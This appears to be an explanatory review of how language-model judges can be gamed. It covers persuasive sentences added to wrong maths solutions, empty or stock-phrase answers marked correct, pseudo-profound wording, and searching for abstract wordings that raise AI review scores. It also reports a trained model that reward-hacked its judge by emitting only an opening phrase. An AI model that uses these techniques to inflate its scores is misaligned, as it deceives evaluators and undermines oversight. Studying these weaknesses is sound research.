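# When AI judges score the appearance of depth: rubrics, model-written benchmarks and real difficulty

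## What is a rubric score, and how can it part from quality?

In AI research, a judge is a language model that scores or compares texts written by other models or by people. Developers rely on judges because many tasks have no answer key and expert readers are slow and expensive. A program can check that a sum comes to 45 or that a piece of code passes its tests, but it cannot check in the same way whether a medical explanation is complete or a mathematics problem is interesting.

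To make marking more consistent, developers usually give the judge a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria, often weighted. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a marker's unspoken sense of quality into explicit standards that other markers can apply. The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met. The software presented in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends the judge each criterion in a separate request, because a judge that weighs several qualities at once tends to let its view of one affect its marks for the others.

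Real rubrics can be long. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. For HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a desired feature and negative for an unwanted one. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the text and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The score is

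$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric score is the combined weight of the positive criteria that the text meets and the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the positive criteria have a total weight of 8 and a single negative criterion, "contains a factual error", has a weight of 2. A text that meets every positive criterion but contains an error scores 8/10, or 0.8. A blank page scores 2/10, or 0.2, because it contains no error. Rao and Callison-Burch use a variant that subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. Under their formula, the text with the error scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75, and the blank page scores 0.

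Neither formula accounts for how the judge reached a verdict. A criterion marked as met adds its full weight even if the author only claims that the text has the quality.

### What models now write

Language models have also begun to write the problems, the rubrics or both for some tests, which are called model-written benchmarks. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had between six and eight models write questions for each of nine tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, 16,669 questions in all. The models had to fill quotas at five levels of difficulty and label each question's level themselves. Programs could mark most of the answers, but about 22% needed a judge with a rubric.

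Writing a good problem and recognising one are separate skills. *AutoCode* (2025), a study of models as setters of programming-contest problems, found that about 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. It also found that models were unreliable at assessing a problem's quality directly.

Models write rubrics mainly because experts are expensive. Chen and colleagues describe several methods. A model may break the task's instructions into a checklist, compare good answers with bad ones and turn the differences into criteria, or write new criteria as it marks. One model can therefore write a problem, set the criteria for a good problem and award the marks without anyone trying to solve it.

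### An invented example

Take an invented case. A developer wants deep mathematics problems and has a judge score candidates out of 8.

Problem A reads: "What is the remainder when 1,234 is divided by 5?" The answer is 4, and most schoolchildren could find it. In an added note, its author claims that the problem depends on a non-obvious insight, has an elegant solution and unites number theory with algebra. Problem B, which has no added note, is a two-line question about a random walk on a network. Most strong solvers fail it, and its short solution depends on an idea few of them think of.

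| Criterion | Weight | Problem A (easy, with note) | Problem B (hard, no note) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a non-obvious insight | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has an elegant solution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combines two areas of mathematics | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is clearly stated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The judge gave Problem B credit only for surface features, namely a clear statement and mentions of both a network and chance. A marker who had worked through both problems would have given 1 point to Problem A and all 8 to Problem B. The judge gave Problem A its other 7 points for presentation, meaning how a text is worded, formatted and framed, including what its author claims about it. The rubric was supposed to reward substance, meaning what the text establishes or demands, regardless of what anyone says about it.

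### Three ways for the score to go wrong

**A judge can misapply a sound criterion.** The judge accepted the author's claim that Problem A combines two areas, though anyone who knows some mathematics can see that it does not. To estimate how common such errors are, Mahmoud and colleagues compared five models' verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, gave credit that the panel refused in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. GPT-5 did so in 4.4% and 4.1%. All five models erred more often by giving credit than by withholding it.

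That panel also consisted of models, so it is a stronger reference but not the truth. Comparisons with people have given mixed results. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash mark college chemistry answers, and it agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, or 80.7% when it had first seen five marked examples. In *R2-Write* (2026), a study of open-ended writing, human experts agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations that three judges produced on 100 cases. However, the experts could see the judge's score and reasons, which made it easier to agree than if they had marked blind.

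**A rubric can omit what matters.** The invented rubric has no criterion for whether the problem has a correct answer, so even a flawless judge would give full marks to a deep-looking problem that cannot be solved. Mahmoud and colleagues separate this fault from the judge's own errors with a second comparison, in which they look for answers that strong judges prefer when they have the rubric but rate worse when they mark without one. Chen and colleagues also report a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true measure of quality has no correlation with the rubric's score. The proof shows only that such a measure exists, so experiments are still needed to find how far a particular rubric's score departs from quality on a particular task.

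**A criterion can require something that no one can see by reading**, and difficulty is the main case. Judged difficulty is a reader's estimate, while measured difficulty comes from solvers' attempts and is usually given as the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked 12 models to read 359 questions from licensing examinations for American doctors and physician assistants and estimate how hard each would be for candidates. They compared these estimates with candidates' real results, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The best model reached 0.44 on the doctors' questions and 0.49 on the physician assistants' questions.

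Xiong and colleagues then supplied a rubric describing what tends to make a question hard, which Claude Opus 5 had derived from real candidates' results on other questions. With the rubric, all five commercial models ranked the questions by difficulty slightly or clearly less accurately on both examinations, so it did not make up for the missing attempts.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge give a third verdict, "cannot assess", when a text has too little information to show whether it meets a criterion. A judge that can only answer "met" or "not met" has to guess in those cases, and the author's note may be the only thing on the page it can base the guess on.

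### Proxies, and the essay graders that came first

A rubric score is a proxy score, a number used in place of a quality that no one can measure directly. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, called such a quality a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". His computer could not tell whether a student chose words well, but it could count uncommon words, which students with better diction probably use more often. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this with guessing that someone who owns a large library is well read. The guess is usually right, but people can also buy books just for display.

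In 2014 Perelman and three students built BABEL, a program that turned one to three keywords into fluent nonsense. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, where a program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen received a 6, including one that contained the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

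Researchers at Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The program added up features that usually accompany good writing, such as correct spelling, transition words, varied sentences and rare vocabulary, and the nonsense essays had many of them. Cahill and colleagues point out that human raters also mark the essays in high-stakes examinations, and that an essay goes to further expert readers if there is a large disagreement.

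They responded with a detector that caught every BABEL essay in their test set. Perelman replied that no student could have used BABEL in an examination room. Students could still pad their essays and memorise long words, which the detector would almost certainly miss. These figures do not apply to modern judges, because a language model processes far more of a text than e-rater did. But a rubric score still adds up separate signs of quality.

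### Reward hacking without training or intent

Reward hacking means raising a proxy score without improving the quality it stands for. It is best known from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, but it can also happen without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three routes: changing the model's internal parameters, selecting among its outputs and revising its standing instructions. In one production system described in the paper, a revised instruction led the model to use vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The share of its explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects did not change.

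Wahi stresses that the process requires no understanding of the judge's weakness. Keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough, as the invented rubric shows. Suppose a model adds a boastful note to one draft in 20, every such draft scores 8, and no other draft scores more than 7. A developer who takes a single draft gets a boastful one 5% of the time. If the developer instead generates $N$ drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is boastful is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 40% for 10 drafts and 96% for 64. This increase comes from the selection alone, without the model learning anything or aiming to deceive anyone.

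Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form of this argument. Rank a model's possible drafts by score, from $u = 0$ at the bottom to $u = 1$ at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of drafts at rank $u$. The expected quality of the best-scoring of $N$ drafts is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top scores as the number of drafts, $N$, grows. At 64 drafts, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A judge can therefore be accurate on ordinary drafts, do well in any test that averages over them, and still choose badly because it is wrong about that top 1%. Adding drafts lowers the winner's quality only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and with many drafts the shape of $Q$ at the top end matters most.

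*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which true quality fell as soon as selection began. There is also evidence from robotics that the very highest score is less reliable. In one simulated setting in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot completed 53.0% of its tasks safely when it chose randomly among candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, and 48.7% when it always chose the highest-scoring action.

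It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Gui and colleagues examined existing collections of model answers in several fields, they found few declines, all in code generation. The answers came from tasks with checkable results, and trained scoring models had ranked them, not judges with rubrics. Their method for detecting such declines also requires the true outcome for each answer. Developers usually write rubrics for insight or elegance because they have no such outcomes.

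## Does confident or profound-sounding wording raise a judge's score?

In the invented example, Problem A gained most of its marks from a boastful note. Researchers have run similar tests on real judges by changing a text's wording but not its substance and comparing the scores. Persuasive or impressive wording often raises the score, but the amount varies greatly between judges, and a few judges mark it down.

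### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose mathematics because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong solution correct. They took 40 questions from one test and up to 100 from each of five others, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in the calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added text using one of seven persuasion techniques.

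The table shows how often each technique raised the score for four of the judges. Four judges and six tests make 24 combinations.

| Technique | What the added language does | Combinations in which the score rose (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Stresses the care taken over the solution and asks for fair treatment in return | 23 |
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar solutions before | 22 |
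| Identity | Claims that agreeing fits the judge's purpose as a logical model | 20 |
| Authority | Claims that a mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 |
| Majority | Claims that 93% of people agree | 11 |
| Pity | Admits weaknesses and pleads difficult circumstances | 7 |

Consistency produced the largest increases, averaging 3.55% in the combinations where the score rose. Authority and reciprocity are most similar to the note on Problem A because they make claims about the solution itself. Several of the reciprocity sentences describe the solution as clear and well reasoned, and the judges' instructions listed clarity of reasoning among the qualities to score.

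An average that leaves out failed attempts overstates the effect of persuasion, so the next table averages the published changes over all 42 combinations of technique and test, for nine of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Average score for wrong solutions, without persuasion (of 5) | Scores that rose (of 42) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 2.99 | 37 | +5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43 | 37 | +3.1% |
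| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | 34 | +2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.51 | 40 | +1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.38 | 30 | +1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.87 | 23 | +0.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 4.04 | 25 | +0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 14 | −0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 | 11 | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but about half of the 42 scores would rise even if the added language had only random effects. GPT-4.1 mini and LLaMA 3.1 70B were close to that level, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lowered their scores more often than they raised them. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six tests to solutions that came with a claim that most people agreed. Almost half of the figure for LLaMA 3.2 1B comes from two increases of more than 40% on the 40-question test, so that figure should also be read with caution.

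Most of the changes were small. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a rise of 3.1% is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The scores judges gave without any persuasion are a bigger concern. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave solutions with deliberate errors an average of more than 4 out of 5, although some partial credit was reasonable because the instructions also covered clarity and completeness.

Combining techniques raised scores more. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, depending on the test, while consistency and identity together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%. This was the most effective pair, so the larger gains are what a determined author could achieve rather than what a typical one would.

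A small change can matter more when a judge has to pick a winner. Hwang and colleagues also had the same judge compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, with persuasion added only to solution A. They ran each comparison in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. Without persuasion, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. With an appeal to consistency, A won 42% and B won 40.5%, so A overtook B mainly by winning comparisons that had been ties. With a plea for pity, A won only 35.5% and B won 45%.

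The experiments had no neutral control, such as an added sentence about the weather, so it is unclear how much of the change came simply from adding text. Sentences appealing to pity also lengthened the solution but mostly did not raise its score, which suggests that content mattered. Hwang and colleagues also did not add persuasion to correct solutions. If persuasion raised the scores of correct and incorrect solutions equally, a judge would still rank them properly whenever every solution included it.

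They also tried two changes to the judge's instructions, again with Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but not of identity or reciprocity. Asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a score tended to strengthen the effect of persuasion, because the judge repeated the persuasive claims in its explanation.

Telling an AI judge who wrote a text can influence its assessment, even if the text itself doesn't change. Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics, changing only what they told the models about who had written each one. Their employer, the University of Zurich, reports that the assessments were biased only when the models were told the source.

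### Near-empty answers marked correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges could be fooled even when they had the correct answer and only had to compare a response with it. They noticed this while training a model on a judge's verdicts. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only a short opening phrase, of the kind that normally comes before a solution, and the judge kept marking it correct.

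Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, three were stock English openings, and three were the word for "solution" in another language. The judges saw the question, the correct answer and one of these responses, and had to decide whether the two answers matched. The questions came from five collections, three in mathematics and two covering a range of subjects.

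The table shows the share of empty responses that each judge accepted, which should be zero. It also shows how closely the judges agreed with the researchers on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
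| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to mark answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Tests made up of ordinary answers seldom include one that is only a colon, so a good average can hide errors on such rare texts, as it can in selection among drafts.

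A judge's error rate also depended heavily on the questions, so a low rate on one set is little evidence of a low rate on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses in one of the general collections but 28.2% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. o1 accepted 17.6% on primary-school arithmetic and 0.4% on the competition problems.

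To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 marked answers that an earlier team had used to train a judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. These first sentences typically restate the task without solving any of it. After training on all 180,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, none of which had appeared in the added examples. Its agreement with people stayed at 0.90.

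Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in marking answers. The same model trained on only the original 160,000 answers accepted just 1.1%, compared with 12.6% before any such training. Adding the 20,000 openings removed most of the remaining errors, including a rate of more than 10% for one stock phrase in a general collection. Zhao and colleagues tested only empty responses and openings. They did not test closing phrases that a model might use to suggest it has checked its answer, which they leave for later work.

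Blocking a list of known phrases would offer less protection, because a search for expressions similar in meaning to the tested openings found new ones. GPT-4o accepted one of these, a two-word phrase, in 16.1% of primary-school arithmetic cases.

### Sentences that sound deep and mean nothing

The mathematics experiments concern correctness, which a judge could in principle check. Depth is harder to check, but psychologists already have a test for it that uses pseudo-profound sentences, which are grammatical and sound meaningful but have no clear meaning. One example is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." In 2015, Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound").

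Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same task to GPT-4 and five smaller models, using 30 pseudo-profound sentences, ten mundane ones and ten motivational ones. On average, the models rated the pseudo-profound sentences 3.70, while people rated them 2.56. One small model, Tk-Instruct, instead rated every kind of sentence too low.

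GPT-4 rated mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound sentences all higher than people did, by similar amounts, so its result does not show a particular bias towards nonsense. For four of the smaller models, the gap was largest for the pseudo-profound sentences or existed only there. In a rubric score, overrating everything does less harm than overrating nonsense in particular, because raising every text by a similar amount does not change the ranking.

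When the instructions included one or more example sentences with suitable ratings, GPT-4's scores for the pseudo-profound sentences fell and no longer differed measurably from people's, while its other ratings did not change. The examples helped the smaller models less. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

These models are now several generations old. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with a plain passage about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the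 models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were almost complete nonsense, and the models consistently rated nonsense above plainer text.

The preference persisted when the models used their reasoning mode, in which they work through a question before answering. Heilig also found that inserting nonsense into an argument could raise or lower a model's assessment of it. The news report gives no scores, so the effect cannot be compared with the 2023 figures. Literary quality is also less clearly defined than profundity, since a reader may reasonably prefer a strange sentence to a dull one. Changing the assessment of an argument because of a meaningless addition is harder to defend.

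Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT described some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, the published phrases no longer show how the model treats unfamiliar nonsense, so anyone who repeats the test needs new phrases.

Unusual vocabulary alone probably does not explain Heilig's result. *What is Good?* (2026) took literary passages, weakened one feature at a time, and had two models rate them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by only 0.41 points on average, with a spread of 0.46. Damaging its structure lowered the score by 2.8 points, and damaging its voice lowered it by 2.3. The two experiments are compatible if a dense, atmospheric voice is what raises scores, though removing a feature from good prose may not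 have exactly the opposite effect of adding it to plain prose. *What is Good?* also found that the models' stated reasons did not always match their scores, so asking a judge to explain a score is not enough to establish what raised it.

### Why does wording move a judge?

A model may have learned to associate style with quality. In the texts it was trained on, people who write with care often have something to say, so careful or elevated wording becomes evidence of good content. This would resemble e-rater's use of rare words as a proxy for quality, except that nobody chose the feature. Training on human preferences might strengthen the association. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found a hint of this when the version of Llama-2 trained with human feedback gave every statement a higher profundity rating than the version without it. However, they compared versions within only one family of models,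 and the higher ratings could equally reflect a general tendency to agree.

A learned association fits Heilig's results and the success of worked examples, which show a model cases where its usual rule fails. It fits the results for empty responses much less well. A judge might associate an opening phrase with the solutions that usually follow it, but a blank space contains no wording that could prompt such an association.

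Another explanation is that judges fall back on cheap cues when checking is costly. Reading that an expert has approved a solution takes less work than finding the error in it. If this were the main cause, wording should matter most on hard questions and least when the judge has the answer in front of it or takes time to reason. The evidence is mostly unfavourable:

- With the correct answer supplied, checking cost almost nothing, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two thirds of the empty responses. It accepted more of them on primary-school arithmetic (87.6%) than on competition problems (54.0%).
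- In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, consistency raised Qwen 2.5 72B's scores by 5.4% on simple arithmetic problems and 3.3% on competition problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, with 2.8% and 8.0%.
- Extra reasoning was no dependable help. For empty responses, Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step five times and take a majority vote. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

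None of this rules the explanation out, because the tests differ in more than difficulty and a judge can write out its reasoning without checking anything.

Errors on empty responses may have a separate cause. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, attributes them to judges solving the question themselves instead of marking the response. If the judge's own answer matches the reference, it may output "yes" even though the response contains no answer. Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on primary-school arithmetic dropped from 87.6% to zero. The explanation would also account for the high error rate on easy questions, which the judge can solve without help. But in one of the general collections the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so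 the errors there must also have another cause.

Larger models might be more prone to this mistake if they are better at solving questions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, however, error rates did not rise steadily with size. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its marking barely agreed with GPT-4o's. Error rates rose for the next sizes up, fell for the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and rose again for the largest two. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges for this reason, although in their own results o1, a leading model, also had a fairly low average error rate.

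Some of the persuasion techniques probably work in yet another way. Appeals to consistency and identity speak directly to the judge and suggest what verdict it should reach. A model trained to be helpful may partly comply, as it would with a user's request. Claims of expert approval contain no such request, so their effect is easier to explain as the judge trusting evidence it shouldn't.

To tell whether a judge has learned to reward impressive wording for its own sake or uses it as a shortcut when checking is hard, an experimenter would have to vary both the wording and the difficulty of checking. The same judge could mark the same wrong solution with and without a boastful note, and with and without the correct answer. If the note works as a shortcut, it should lose most of its effect once the judge has the answer. If the judge rewards impressive wording for its own sake, the effect should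 remain. Hwang and colleagues varied the wording without supplying answers, and Zhao and colleagues supplied answers in every test of their ten responses, so neither set of results can show which explanation is right.

### Are people any better?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that Heilig's effect might not be "so very different for human beings". Shevlin expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots.

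The human ratings of pseudo-profound sentences partly support this. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below 3 as a judgement that a sentence is not profound, so they count people's average rating of 2.56 as correct. But on the scale people used, 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound". The average person therefore found some depth in sentences that had none, and rated them above mundane but meaningful sentences. The models made the same mistake to a greater degree, except that GPT-4 made it no more than people did when given worked examples.

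The comparison between AI judges and people covers only short sentences. Hwang and colleagues did not show their persuasive solutions to human markers, and the people in Zhao and colleagues' study marked ordinary answers, not empty ones. A teacher with the answer key would probably pass empty answers less often than LLaMA3-70B did, so judges and people seem to differ on at least that error.

Pennycook and colleagues found that people with higher verbal intelligence, or a stronger habit of deliberating, were better at recognising empty sentences, so a panel of readers may include one who objects. But a developer who runs a single judge over thousands of texts repeats the same blind spot in every verdict. Heilig found that the effect could also spread between models that judge each other's work during development. Shevlin, too, saw the main danger in processes with little human oversight, which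 the effect could leave "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

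## Do claims of novelty and importance raise the scores of research papers?

Shevlin's example of journals using language models to review submissions is the best-studied case of a judge scoring work on originality and importance. Journals and conferences ask reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, to recommend which submissions to publish. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then give an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). Contribution covers originality, the importance of the question and the likely impact, all of which an author can claim in a sentence.

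Models already write many peer reviews. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 entirely, although the software that detects model-written text makes mistakes. Another large conference, AAAI, has added an official model-written review to its first round.

In experiments, bold claims of novelty raise a judge's rating slightly on average, and cautious wording lowers it more. The rating rises much more when an author tries many wordings and keeps the one a judge rates highest.

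### Papers that claim to be new

In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 98,820 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment in 2021. Three ChatGPT models scored the articles from their titles and abstracts alone, on the assessment's scale of one to four stars. Kousha and Thelwall then searched the abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". To compile the list, they collected 30,303 common three-word sequences, had a model pick out 810 candidates and kept those they both independently accepted.

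About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the phrases. These abstracts scored higher on average in all four broad areas of research, with gaps ranging from 0.080 stars (health and life sciences) to 0.106 stars (social sciences). One of the models also scored originality, significance and rigour separately, and in 30 of 34 fields the gap was largest for originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour.

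The judge may have given higher scores because it believed the authors' claims. But a judge that correctly recognised new work would produce the same pattern, including the larger gap for originality, because researchers who have done something new have more reason to say so. Length may also play a part, since a longer abstract has more room for such a phrase and tends to score higher anyway.

Expert scores for the same articles would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the organisers of the assessment deleted them, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average score of each article's department instead. Relative to that average, ChatGPT ranked articles with a novelty phrase more favourably than other articles in 33 of 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But a department's most and least original articles share the same average, so even a perfect judge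 would rank the most original one above that average. Kousha and Thelwall therefore claim only an association. An experiment would have to change the words and leave the research the same to show that the words themselves affect the score.

### The same research, described boldly or cautiously

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 120 ICLR submissions spread evenly across the range of human reviewers' ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper 12 times. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation in one of two opposite directions, and the models were instructed to preserve the methods, results and findings. Five judges then rated the originals and the rewrites without being told which was which.

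The table shows the change in the overall rating, on the ten-point scale, averaged over both rewriting models, all five judges and two sets of reviewing instructions.

| Aspect of presentation | Stronger version | Change | Opposite version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Emphasises favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 |
| Novelty | Claims novelty assertively | +0.19 | Claims it cautiously | −0.35 |
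| Scope | Describes results broadly | +0.14 | Ties them to the cases tested | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Signposts them | +0.19 | Works them into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical style | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

Caution about novelty lowered scores by almost twice as much as assertiveness raised them, so an author who hedges a claim because the evidence is thin may lose more than a bolder author gains. The share of ratings at 6 or above, the level on the ICLR form that begins to favour acceptance, differed by 12 percentage points between the cautious and assertive versions.

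Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference to the scores. These judges seem to have responded to a paper's claims about its merits rather than to learned-sounding prose. This fits the earlier finding that simpler vocabulary barely lowered the ratings of literary passages.

The judges also differed in how they scored the rewrites. Under the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 rated them 0.22 points below the originals on average, while Qwen 3.5 Flash rated them 0.11 points above. A researcher who tested only bold rewrites, with Sonnet 5 as the only judge, might have concluded that bold claims lower scores. The judges agreed more when bold rewrites were compared with cautious ones, generally rating the bold version of a paper higher.

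Li, Wang and colleagues also told the judge to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Under these stricter instructions, ratings of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effect of wording did not consistently shrink. Hwang and colleagues also got mixed results when they told a judge to ignore persuasion in mathematics solutions.

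### Searching for the wording that scores best

An author with access to a judge can try more than one rewrite. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a model searches for a better abstract and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. They used 100 papers: 40 that ICLR had rejected, 40 model-written papers that a conference for AI-generated research had rejected, and 20 that the journal *Nature Communications* had published. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers.

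The search usually ran for five rounds. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of the abstract, and a judge reviewed the whole paper six times with each version. If the version with the highest average rating scored higher than the current abstract, it became the starting point for the next round. The invented example of the boastful notes also involved selection among drafts, but here each round builds on the best version so far.

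The model followed one of three strategies:

- **Meaning-preserving:** it rephrased the abstract without adding or changing any information.
- **Rewriting:** it wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, so the content could vary but had to remain faithful.
- **Overclaiming:** it exaggerated the paper's contributions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues collected eight reviews of each paper with the old abstract and eight with the new one. When they counted only the best of the three strategies for each of the 80 rejected papers, the average rating rose for more than 60% of the papers and rose significantly for about 38%. Where the rise was significant, it averaged 1.31 points on the ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

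Those means leave out the papers for which the search failed, so they overstate what a typical author would gain. Giving each paper three attempts to pass a test at the 5% level also slightly inflates the share with significant rises, but chance alone would produce such rises for at most 15% of papers, well short of 38%.

Rewriting succeeded more often than overclaiming with both judges, and by a wide margin with GPT-5.4 Mini, so open boasting cannot explain the whole effect. Perhaps a judge that has the full paper can detect when an abstract claims more than the results support, but finds no such conflict when a faithful abstract only chooses its emphasis better. Even the meaning-preserving strategy could have a large effect, in one case raising a paper's rating from 3, a rejection, to 6.

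Rewriting had less effect on the ratings of the published journal articles. It significantly raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for 20% of them, by an average of 0.66 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini's for 5% (one article in 20), which is no more than chance would produce. These articles were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of the judge's input.

For an ICLR paper, the search took about five minutes and cost about one dollar. Abstracts that raised one judge's rating also raised other judges' ratings, though less often, so an author would not need to know which model a conference uses.

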